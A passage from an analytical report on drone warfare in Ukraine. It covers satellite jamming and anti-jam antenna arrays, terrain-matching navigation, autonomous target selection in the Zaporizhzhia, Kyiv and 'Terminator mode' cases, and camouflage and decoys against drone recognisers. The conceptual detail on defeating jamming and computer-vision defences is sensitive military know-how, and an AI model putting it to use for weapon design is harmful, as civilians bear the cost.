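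Official reports have also stopped separating drones shot down from drones suppressed. ArmyInform's *Air Force* (2026) reports 111 of 133 drones "shot down or suppressed" on the night of 24 February, with hits by 19 others. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists electronic warfare among the means used but gives no separate figure for it. The ministry counts 7,143 Shaheds, Gerberas and decoys for that month, 2,688 of them jet-powered, while the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a lower total. The difference may be largely because the ministry includes decoys.

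Interception figures also depend on which losses they count. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff claimed 77% of jet drones "shot down" in late November and 91% of other drones "neutralized". That left 255 jets and about 70 other drones. If the jet figure leaves out drones that lost their way, fewer than 255 jets reached a target.

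The best available figure for electronic warfare's share of successes comes from the trade press. Butterworth-Hayes (2026), in *Counter-UAS industry briefing (2)*, attributes 10% to 25% to electronic warfare and about 70% to interceptor drones. Ukraine reported stopping 5,833 of 6,462 drones in March, so electronic warfare would account for roughly 600 to 1,500 of those stopped.

Cascade, which makes Lima, claims a number near the middle of that range for Lima alone. According to RBC-Ukraine, Cascade had delivered more than 400 systems by May 2026 and said that they had jammed 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months, or about 1,100 a month. Russia launched about 4,500 Shahed-type drones a month in 2025 and more in early 2026, so by Cascade's count Lima jammed between a fifth and a quarter of them. But a jammed drone may still hit something, and a gun crew may shoot it down and claim it too. In October,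 Laichter and Moroziuk stood beside the 112th Brigade's antenna near the Belarusian border as it turned to another part of the sky. They heard a jet engine, and then the Air Force shot the drone down. If the jamming had made it an easier target, officials would still have credited only the Air Force.

Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, calculates that hits rose from about 3% of launches in January 2025 to 17% in December. These figures count every drone that didn't hit as intercepted, including lost drones. Anokhin gives several reasons for the rise, including targets closer to the front, cameras that let operators steer, the large number of launches, and the better antennas Russia had fitted to its drones.

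### The contest over antennas

An ordinary navigation antenna receives signals from all directions. An anti-jam antenna has several small elements side by side, and a jammer's signal reaches each of them at a slightly different moment. With two elements, a processor can shift one element's signal so that the jamming in it lines up with the jamming in the other, then subtract one from the other to cancel the jamming. A satellite's signal comes from a different direction, so its two copies don't line up after the shift and part of it survives.

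In an antenna array with N elements, the processor multiplies each element's signal by a chosen number before adding the signals together. Cancelling a jammer requires these N multipliers to satisfy one equation. Setting them all to zero would satisfy every equation but would also silence the satellites, and another solution is certain to exist only if there are fewer equations than multipliers. The array can therefore block up to N−1 jammers. To overcome it, a defender needs at least N jammers, all within reach of the same drone and in clearly different directions, because two jammers close together count almost as one.

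| Elements | Where they appeared | Most jammers blocked, by the N−1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Earlier Shaheds, later Gerbera decoys | 3 |
| 12 | Gerbera decoys, by May 2026 | 11 |
| 16 | Shaheds, by 2025 | 15 |
| 20 | Expected on Russian drones in September 2026 | 19 |
| 32, as two sets of 16 | Geran-4, September 2026 | 15 on each of two frequency bands |

The entries for the Gerbera come from Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, as reported by RBC-Ukraine. Russia first launched these cheap drones with no protection. Even decoys now carry 12-element antennas, which suggests that the antennas have become much easier to buy. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the 20-element version, also citing Beskrestnov.

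Beskrestnov published photographs of the largest antenna on 30 September. The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company* (2026) traces the antenna's design to the Chinese company Harxon and its factory markings to Alabuga, the Russian industrial zone where the Gerans are built. It adds that more elements make an antenna larger and more expensive.

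Militarnyi's *32-Element CRPA Antenna, Likely Manufactured in Alabuga, Was Found in Downed Geran-4* (2026) explains that the unit is really two 16-element antennas in one housing, each receiving a different satellite frequency band. It therefore can't block 31 jammers on either band, as the number 32 might suggest. The defender has to overcome a 16-element array on each band, with separate transmitters or with stations that split their power between the two.

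That would fit an estimate by intelligence officials and experts that Ukraine needs roughly twice as many jammers for each upgraded Shahed, given in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026), a November report for Defense News. UNN's *рф оснастила "Шахеды", которыми атакует Киев, новыми 32-элементными антеннами* (2026) ("Russia has fitted the Shaheds attacking Kyiv with new 32-element antennas") also says the task has become twice as hard.

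Doubling the number of jammers needed per drone matters because the defender needs that many everywhere it wants protection. If 16 stations must reach the same drone, Ukraine's 400 Lima systems make 25 groups. If it takes 32, they make about 12, and Ukraine has far more cities and power stations than that. Groups can overlap, so the real coverage is probably better, but the trend still favours the attacker. *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 of its Kometa anti-jam modules. That is nearly twice the number of Shahed-type drones it launched in 2025, though some of the modules will go into missiles.

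The N−1 rule isn't a fixed limit for either side. According to Alchemist, cited in the EurAsian Times, Chinese developers found a mathematical way for arrays to resist more jammers than they have elements, and Ukrainian engineers then found a way to stop the arrays identifying where a false signal came from. Alchemist said 32 Lima stations using the Ukrainian method were enough to cut a Kinzhal ballistic missile off from its satellites. The claim is about a missile rather than a drone and comes from a unit that operates Lima, but it suggests that better signals can partly make up for having fewer transmitters.

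### Evidence from other wars

Other conflicts provide less evidence about jamming. Israel acknowledged disrupting GPS in April 2024, when phones in Tel Aviv showed their owners in Beirut. Days later Iran launched about 170 drones, and Israel said that none reached its territory. Aircraft from several countries had shot them down on the way, so the attack is weak evidence about jamming. A failure in October 2024 is more informative, when a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at a base near Binyamina after Israeli forces had tracked it and lost it. Losing track of a drone doesn't prove that it crashed, which also makes Ukraine's old count of lost drones unreliable.

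India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8–9 May 2025, and that Indian forces brought many down by "kinetic and non-kinetic means". Pakistan credited its successes against Indian drones to both weapons and technical measures. Neither government separated the effects of the two, and both wanted to look well defended.

Shahed-type drones have also struck across the Gulf in 2026. Butterworth-Hayes sees the same problem of scale there as in Ukraine, but all the percentages in the briefing come from Ukraine. So far, almost all the evidence for satellite jamming as a mass defence comes from Ukraine, whose forces report on their own success.

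### What it costs everyone else

A satellite jammer blocks the navigation signal for every receiver within range, not just those on drones, and a spoofer can mislead all the receivers it reaches. Terzi and Khomovska treat shifting phone locations during air-raid alerts as a sign of large-scale spoofing.

Jamming and spoofing also disrupt airline flights far from any front. The International Air Transport Association counted a 220% rise in losses of GPS signal between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, found that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day by August 2024, up from 300 in January. False positions can set off ground-collision warnings at cruising height, and crews who get used to ignoring these may ignore a real one. Airliners can fall back on inertial systems and ground beacons, so the usual result is delay and extra work. Finnair stopped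 flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 because the approaches there depended on GPS. Estonia blamed Russia, and Finland's transport agency has linked interference in the region to Russia's defence against Ukrainian drones.

Ships have fewer alternatives, especially in crowded straits. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions around the Gulf. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June. The United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, and nobody has established that interference caused the accident.

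Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, which removed the strongest objection to jamming on this scale. A country at peace can't use the Ukrainian method to protect an airport or a refinery without disrupting civil flights.

### What happens to the warhead

When satellite jamming works, the drone usually misses its target, but it still comes down somewhere with its engine, fuel and up to 90 kg of explosive. Pryamiy, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reports an acknowledgement that suppressed missiles and drones can fall and do damage, and that debris from a weapon destroyed in the air is usually less dangerous than an intact weapon sent off course.

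Pushing a drone two kilometres off course protects a substation surrounded by fields, but in a large city it may only change which building the drone hits. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov says that Kyiv now has one electronic "dome" against satellite guidance and another against radio control, yet drones that need neither signal still struck the centre on 2 December. A city's defenders still have to shoot down even the drones that do need satellites, preferably before they reach the built-up area.

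## How much can drones now do without a pilot or a signal?

A drone that has lost both its pilot and its satellite signal can still reach a target if its software provides terminal guidance, image-based navigation, autonomous target selection or some combination of these. Ukraine already uses terminal guidance on a large scale, and Russia's newest jet drones carry image-based navigation. The public evidence for autonomous target selection in combat consists of a few cases, all reported by one side.

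### Terminal guidance

The pilot flies by video until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen. From then on, the software looks for the same pattern of pixels in each new frame. If the pattern slips to the left, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting until impact. This tracking needs no radio link, so it works when the signal is jammed. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons", 2026), by the Ukrainian investigators at Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology outlet AIN, notes that it also helps without jamming, because hills and buildings can block the signal when a drone flies low.

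The software can only follow a target that covers enough pixels. If a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view, a six-metre truck covers about 16 pixels at 300 metres and about five at 1 km. CSIS reported in 2025, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, that the lock-on distance had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions.

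Whether 1 km is far enough depends on where the jammer breaks the pilot's link. The table reuses the earlier jamming example. The jammer is beside the target and is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, except in the last row.

| Pilot's radio and position | Jammer breaks the link at | Lock-on at 300 m | Lock-on at 1 km | Lock-on at 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio, pilot 8 km away | 2.5 km | Too late | Too late | Too late |
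| Ordinary radio, pilot or relay 2 km away | 0.6 km | Too late | In time | In time |
| Radio that tolerates 100 times more jamming, pilot 8 km away | 0.25 km | Just in time | In time | In time |
| The same tolerant radio, jammer 16 times as powerful | 1 km | Too late | Borderline | In time |

In the top row, the drone has to cover 1.5 km alone before its software can lock on from 1 km. That takes 90 seconds at 60 km/h, during which a truck doing 40 km/h travels 1 km. Terminal guidance therefore does little for a pilot with a poor radio. It helps most when the pilot has a good radio or a nearby relay, because it covers the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest. To beat it, the defender has to break the radio link before the software locks on.

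#### What the success rates mean

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS uses the term for software that steers a drone without constant manual control, including over the last stretch to the target. It also says units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are roughly consistent, since a successful strike takes nearly seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and about 1.3 at 75%.

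These figures come from interviews, some with people who make the equipment, and not from a trial in which drones with and without the software attacked the same targets. "Success" is also loosely defined. Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point, and CSIS says the precision is not very high. A drone that explodes a few metres from a truck could count as a success even if the truck still runs.

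The size of the gain also depends on the starting rate. CSIS describes a three- to fourfold gain from a rate of 10–20%, which is close to what a Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024 for new pilots. The same official put most units at 30–50%, and for them a rise to 70–80% would be a 1.4- to 2.7-fold gain.

Even the smaller gain is worth paying for. A $350 drone that hits 40% of the time costs $875 per hit. If the software raises the rate to 75%, a drone costing about $650 has the same cost per hit, so the software and its computer are worth about $300 per drone. For a new pilot whose hit rate rises from 15% to 75%, they are worth about $1,400. The software is most valuable to the least experienced crews, and CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

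#### How many are in use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The numbers have grown since. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI on FPV drones to 2025 and on mid-range fixed-wing drones to the spring of 2026, when the mid-range drones began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 km from the front. Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of mid-range drones a year, but no public count shows how many carry the software. There is also no 2026 hit rate to compare with CSIS's figures.

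The Ukrainian National Guard's switch to fibre-optic drones suggests that jamming is still a substantial problem, although Axe thinks terminal guidance has largely solved it. A force that trusted terminal guidance to defeat jamming would have little reason to buy so much expensive cable, at least for short-range drones. This reasoning doesn't apply to mid-range drones, which fly beyond the reach of any cable in use.

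The software also loses targets. CSIS reports that sensors can malfunction in harsh weather and that the software has difficulty with fast-moving or camouflaged targets. If a truck disappears behind trees after the drone loses its link, the pilot can't mark it again, and the software may lock onto a similar-looking object nearby. Defenders can try to cause such mistakes with smoke, decoys and camouflage.

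### Image-based navigation

Terminal guidance doesn't help a drone that is still hundreds of kilometres from its target. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, a long-range drone falls back on its inertial sensors, which drift by around 2 km for every 100 km flown. Image-based navigation corrects this drift by comparing photographs from a camera under the drone with stored images of the ground whose coordinates are known. The software takes the location of the best match as the drone's position.

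The method dates from the 1980s, when the United States used it on Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile carries a version that weighs about 20 kg and runs on a 1980s processor. Molfar and AIN report that a computer the size of a credit card can now run it, which makes it cheap and light enough for a drone.

Russia's terrain-matching system for drones is called Susanin. In October, Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, said that Russia had fitted it to the Geran-4 and Geran-5 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, 2026). Its stored pictures come from Google's maps, according to Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). Molfar and AIN also list the Molniya, a cheap plywood drone, among the aircraft that use Susanin.

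Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, draws largely on Russian military channels to explain how the drone's navigation methods work together. The drone compares pictures only at planned checkpoints, and if it finds no match, it flies on by inertial sensors to the next. Where it can still receive satellite navigation, it uses that to narrow the search area.

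Missing a checkpoint makes the next one harder to match because drift accumulates. After 20 km without a correction, the drone is about 400 metres off, so the software has to search a few hundred metres on either side of where it expects to be. After 100 km the error is about 2 km and the search area is 25 times as large, which raises the chance of a false match because more places in it look alike. The last correction matters most. If it comes 5 km before the target, the drone arrives about 100 metres off, enough to hit the wrong building. Susanin therefore makes a final correction just before the target, and Russian sources claim an accuracy of a few metres.

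Beskrestnov disputes that. 24 Kanal's *Не реагирует на РЭБ* (2026) ("Unaffected by electronic warfare") reports that he called the system imperfect and inaccurate in a post of 3 December. It adds that Russia is still testing the system in the field. Neither side has published test results, and each has reasons to slant its account.

#### Weather, darkness and old pictures

The camera needs a clear view of ground with distinct features. Kryzhanivska reports that fog, heavy rain, haze and darkness sharply reduce Susanin's effectiveness. It works best over cities because of their straight lines and sharp contrasts. It follows roads, power lines and riverbeds over plains. In hilly country, shadows make landmarks harder to read, so it serves mainly as a backup. It is nearly useless over open water, snowfields, steppe and desert. A drone that crosses 100 km of sea could therefore be about 2 km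 off when it reaches the coast, where it can first correct its position.

The stored images also go out of date. New buildings, floods and felled forests change what the camera sees, and a commercial map image may be several years old or show another season. Heavy fighting changes the ground even faster.

It isn't clear how far darkness protects Ukraine. Kryzhanivska describes the system as designed mainly for daytime use. But *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning in October that Ukraine might have to consider blackouts again, starting with roads and highways, if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. Lit roads would presumably give the camera the lines it needs. Ukrainian intelligence also found a two-band camera on the newest Geran-5 variant, and if one of the bands is infrared, darkness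 will matter less.

Stanovych adds that Russia is studying how to navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, which varies slightly from place to place. Navigation by this method would need no light and no view of the ground. Beskrestnov describes it as research, not equipment in use.

### Autonomous target selection

In autonomous target selection, software rather than the pilot marks the target. Developers train the software on labelled pictures, for example of tanks or fuel containers. In flight, it compares the camera image with what it learned and scores each possible match. If a score is high enough, the drone treats that object as its target, and terminal guidance steers the drone to it.

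The step from one to the other is therefore small. Molfar and AIN write that it takes a more powerful computer, which is an ordinary civilian product, and that removing the operator's final approval is not a technical problem. This makes the ability hard to verify from outside. Two drones with the same camera and computer can differ only in their software, so that one waits for a person's approval and the other doesn't.

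According to Molfar and AIN, Russia wants drones that can choose their own targets because long-range drones could then attack moving targets without a satellite service or a chain of relays. A drone that can neither communicate nor choose a target can only attack fixed places whose coordinates it already has.

Molfar and AIN also argue that a 25% error rate wouldn't deter Russia, since it can send more drones. Sending more does make up for missed targets, but the drones that choose wrongly still explode somewhere, and sending twice as many doubles the number of wrong choices.

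How often the software chooses wrongly depends heavily on where it searches. Suppose it recognises 90% of fuel tanks and mistakes 1% of other objects for one. At a petrol station with two tanks and 20 other objects of similar size, it would average 1.8 correct detections and 0.2 false ones. Over a city district with two tanks and 1,000 other objects, it would average the same 1.8 correct detections but 10 false ones, so about 85% of its detections would be wrong. A person who limits the search tightly before launch can therefore prevent many of these errors.

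### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times later reported that software, not a pilot, had guided the drone in its final stretch, citing Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons.

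The Molniya drones carried video cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so the experts could read it. They found pictures of the terrain along the route, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

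The investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and left the software to pick the exact target there. The Insider reports that the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there before reaching a tank.

The missing antennas and the radio silence make a pilot very unlikely. A pilot can control a fibre-optic drone without an antenna, but such a drone carries a spool of cable, and neither account mentions one. The terrain pictures suggest image-based navigation, which could have guided the drone to a fixed point without it choosing a target. The main evidence that the drone chose its own target is therefore the code, which only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined.

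Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the parts were its own, denied selling them in Russia, and said they are widely available through resellers. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose, or tried to choose, what to hit there. The drone flew into an obstacle that a pilot watching the video might have avoided, in a place where people were bound to be close to the target. The deaths don't appear to have resulted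 from the software misidentifying a target.

### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

The attack on Kyiv five months later was larger and is harder to interpret. Throughout the day, 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, according to *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). The authorities reported damage to four apartment buildings, an educational institution, the National Opera, the German Embassy and 37 vehicles. The casualty count rose through the day, and *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10* (Heins, 2026) reports ten dead, including a 16-year-old, and 59 injured.

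In the first of two posts explaining the pattern, published on the day of the attack, Beskrestnov said that because of the two jamming "domes" over Kyiv, the drones were guiding themselves and hitting the city essentially "anywhere". He added that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that Russia had used a different algorithm this time.

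Beskrestnov gave the history in his second post, on 3 December, and Ukrinform's Japanese service has the fuller account. Ukraine built the satellite-jamming dome in response to years of attacks. Russia then began piloting drones by radio, and Kyiv went through what Beskrestnov called a month of hell, with hits on bridges, warehouses, petrol stations and businesses. Ukraine hurriedly added the radio-jamming dome, which Safronov (2026) reported on 2 November in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*. For some weeks, jammed drones circled over the city searching for a signal, which gave air defence crews more time to shoot them down. Beskrestnov wrote that Russia responded with Susanin, which jamming doesn't affect.

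The time, the damage, the deaths and the number of drones are well documented, though that number comes from Ukrainian sources. Beskrestnov is the main source for the two domes and the jets' guidance. He is well informed, but as an adviser on defence technology he has an interest in showing that the jamming works.

Even if he is right about the guidance, that doesn't settle who or what chose the targets. He is quoted as speaking of autonomous *guidance*, and the claim that jamming forced the drones to select targets with on-board systems is The New Voice of Ukraine's paraphrase. The system he named the next day, Susanin, is for navigation. A drone using it could fly to a point that a Russian planner chose before launch and miss because its camera found a poor match or none. From the ground, such misses would look random even though a person had chosen every target.

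Software may also have chosen some of the targets. One version of the Geran-4 has a camera seeker, and the newest Geran-5 has a similar tracker. But the accounts of the attack include no recovered code or list of target types like the one from Zaporizhzhia. Without either, a city block hit by an inaccurate drone looks the same as one hit because software chose the wrong target.

The damage also doesn't show where the drones were heading, because when air defence crews hit a drone over the centre, the wreckage falls where it was hit. A drone struck near the entrance to the German Embassy at around 4 p.m., and falling debris set cars on fire, according to Meduza's *Russian drones hit central Kyiv, killing at least 6* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drone debris sets cars ablaze near Kyiv opera house* (2026) attributes the fires in the same district to debris alone.

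The drones were most likely steering by camera to preset points, though not accurately. If so, the domes stopped the two methods they were built to stop. But they didn't protect the people living under them. Strikes on apartment buildings replaced the strikes that Russian pilots had aimed at bridges and warehouses. Beskrestnov said that electronic warfare can neither bring a Shahed down nor send it to a particular area. He also said that Ukraine makes its own jammers but has to import the missiles that shoot the drones down.

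### Ukraine's own test

Ukraine may have used autonomous target selection before Russia did. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. A crew sent ten quadcopters towards the front with no video and no connection to an operator, in what he called "Terminator mode". The software was meant to find and attack whatever was there. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

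Nobody could watch the attack, so the unit flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If one drone hit each of these, about seven of the ten had no effect visible from the later flights. The crew inferred the deaths from what was left on the ground, so their account can't show what the software recognised or whether it mistook anything for a soldier.

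The story comes from one person, who makes such systems and wants the rules on them changed. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, with people involved only at the last step. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack and is unlikely to confirm the test. It adds that weapons without a data link leave few operator logs or video feeds, so outsiders may never be able to check such claims.

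If the test took place as described, it gave the software more freedom than the Zaporizhzhia drones had. The operator of those drones had chosen a petrol station as the target, while the quadcopters were given only a stretch of front line. The test was a one-off, which one academic who spoke to New Scientist took as a sign that keeping people involved works better militarily. The lack of a repeat could equally reflect the legal ban, or software that wasn't ready in 2024. Ukraine has since resumed testing. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are trying out systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

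### Have true swarms fought?

None of these cases shows a true swarm. The six or so drones at Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, so they can't have been exchanging messages by radio. Small Wars Journal calls the ten Ukrainian quadcopters a small swarm, but the published accounts don't describe them communicating. There is no public evidence that the 29 jets over Kyiv coordinated, and according to Beskrestnov they were flying through heavy radio jamming.

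Sharing information would have let the drones divide the targets among themselves. If six drones each pick at random among six equally good targets, they hit about four on average, because some pick the same one. A swarm that divides the targets could hit all six. Drones with identical software may do worse than random choice, since they may all prefer the same target, such as the largest or the nearest.

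Ukraine's drones with Swarmer software coordinate with one another, but people approve the strikes. In 2025 CSIS judged swarming to be at the stage of small-scale experiments. Newer evidence shows larger groups but does not change that assessment much. Large uncrewed attacks are not necessarily swarms. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the machines remotely.

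So far, choosing targets and cooperating in flight have appeared in different weapons. Jamming may be one reason, because a drone gains most from choosing its own target when it can't communicate, but a swarm needs to communicate to cooperate.

The newest Geran-5 variant already has most of the hardware a swarm would need. Ukrainian intelligence found a camera, a small computer, a target tracker and a mesh modem on the one it examined, according to Kryzhanivska. The known use of those modems is carrying a pilot's commands and video. Evidence of a real swarm would be recovered software that assigns targets among several drones, or an attack in which the remaining drones change course after one is shot down. Neither has been made public.

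## Can camouflage, decoys and smoke fool a drone's camera?

A drone that steers by its camera can fly past radio and satellite jammers, but it still needs a usable picture of its target or the ground below. Defenders can spoil that picture with smoke, covers, paint, dummies or bright light. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend passive measures alongside weapons, because no air defence gives complete protection at all times.

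How well camouflage, decoys and smoke work depends on the drone's software. Terminal guidance follows whatever a pilot has marked, as long as it stays visible and distinct. Autonomous target selection relies on an image recogniser, a program that sorts objects into types and can get the type wrong.

### How a recogniser scores an object

The recogniser's score for an object, say from 0 to 1, depends on how closely the object's shape, texture, markings and colours match those in the training pictures. If the developers set the threshold at 0.5, a truck that scores 0.9 is a possible target and a haystack that scores 0.2 isn't.

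Nets, trees and smoke hide the truck's features from the camera. A decoy shows those features where there is no truck, and it has to score above the threshold to draw an attack. A misleading pattern leaves the truck in full view but changes its appearance enough to lower its score below the threshold.

Smoke blocks a pilot's view as well as the software's, and a decoy has to convince whoever approves the attack. But a pattern that lowers the software's detection score may make a truck stand out to a pilot, who can mark it by hand. Bold stripes may even help the drone follow the truck on its final approach, because sharp contrasts are easy to track from frame to frame. Misleading patterns are therefore most useful where jamming has already cut the drone off from its pilot.

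### Smoke, heat covers and dazzling lasers

Bad weather gives some idea of what smoke can do. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that can significantly weaken ordinary and infrared cameras. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested one vehicle detector on aerial photographs, then tested it again after adding artificial fog, rain, snow or changes of light to most of them. Its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 56% to 34%.

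Smoke drifts away in the wind, so a defender has to release it at the right moment. A drone that loses sight of its target can also hold its course. If smoke blinds a drone flying at 60 km/h when it is 300 metres from a truck, the drone reaches the truck's last seen position 18 seconds later. In that time a truck doing 40 km/h moves 200 metres, but a parked one is still there. Ordinary smoke blocks heat radiation less well than visible light, so a thermal camera may see through it.

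Thermal cameras are a problem for paint too. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Canada's Project Ploughshares, says in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana, that a painted pattern doesn't change how a vehicle looks in infrared. Nick Reynolds of RUSI says in the same report that much depends on whether crews combine the paint with thermal camouflage. Heat-masking covers suit parked vehicles better than moving ones, because a running engine has to shed heat.

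A dazzling laser floods the camera's sensor with light. It needs much less power than a laser that burns through the airframe, but it works only while the beam stays on the lens, so the crew must find and track each drone. A drone with a second camera that works in another part of the spectrum may keep a usable picture. There seem to be no public counts of drones that missed because of smoke, covers or dazzlers, so the evidence for all three comes more from physics than from combat results.

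### Decoys

Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, according to CSIS. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described a newer version on 2 December 2026, in which Russian troops put a dummy launcher in plain sight near better-hidden real equipment. UNN reported in November that Russian forces were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, covers the same mannequins. None of these reports gives the number of drones that attacked a dummy.

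In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, suggests two tests for a decoy. The enemy should spend more attacking it than it cost, and the deception should give the defender more freedom of action. Cheap drones make the first test hard to pass, since a $2,000 dummy has to absorb about six $350 FPV drones before the enemy has spent more than the defender. The dummy can still pass the second test if it saves one real launcher.

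The share of attacks that decoys absorb depends on how well the drone's software recognises them. Suppose an army has 10 real launchers and 20 dummies. If the software can't tell them apart, two-thirds of the attacks go to dummies. If it rejects nine dummies out of ten, only two draw attacks, and the share falls to one-sixth.

Maurin saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but says that the effect of deception on automated recognisers has been proposed but not observed. Despite selling decoys, Maurin also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to identify known fakes.

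### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

In late May 2026, Russian military trucks began appearing with black-and-white stripes. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes two patterns, one of roughly straight lines and one of leaf-like swirls. Both are in white paint over dark green and cover even the tyres. Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to counter the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine has used against supply convoys since the spring.

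The idea dates from the First World War, when the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised "dazzle" patterns that made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. The paint works differently against software. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the software was trained on. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) explains that recognisers often depend on a few specific features and fail when something unexpected covers them.

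In 2023 satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Moore gave no figures, but had less reason than the Russians to exaggerate how well the tactic works.

Neither side has shown that the stripes save trucks. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised to "hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", UNITED24 Media reported. One of the Russian bloggers also thought the paint unlikely to affect modern algorithms, and that opinion deserves more weight because the blogger's own side uses the paint. Comparing losses among painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads would provide better evidence.

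The stripes' effect also depends on who chooses the Hornet's target, and accounts differ. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology programme, says that a human always authorises the strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *Ukraine*, another France 24 reprint, that the drone can select a truck without a link to its pilot. If Brave1 is right, an operator can mark a striped truck that the software has missed, but if Barros is right, the stripes might save a truck whenever the link is down.

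### Experiments with printed patterns

Researchers with access to a detector can use a computer to design a confusing pattern instead of guessing at one. The computer adjusts the pattern step by step until the detector's score for the object behind it is as low as possible.

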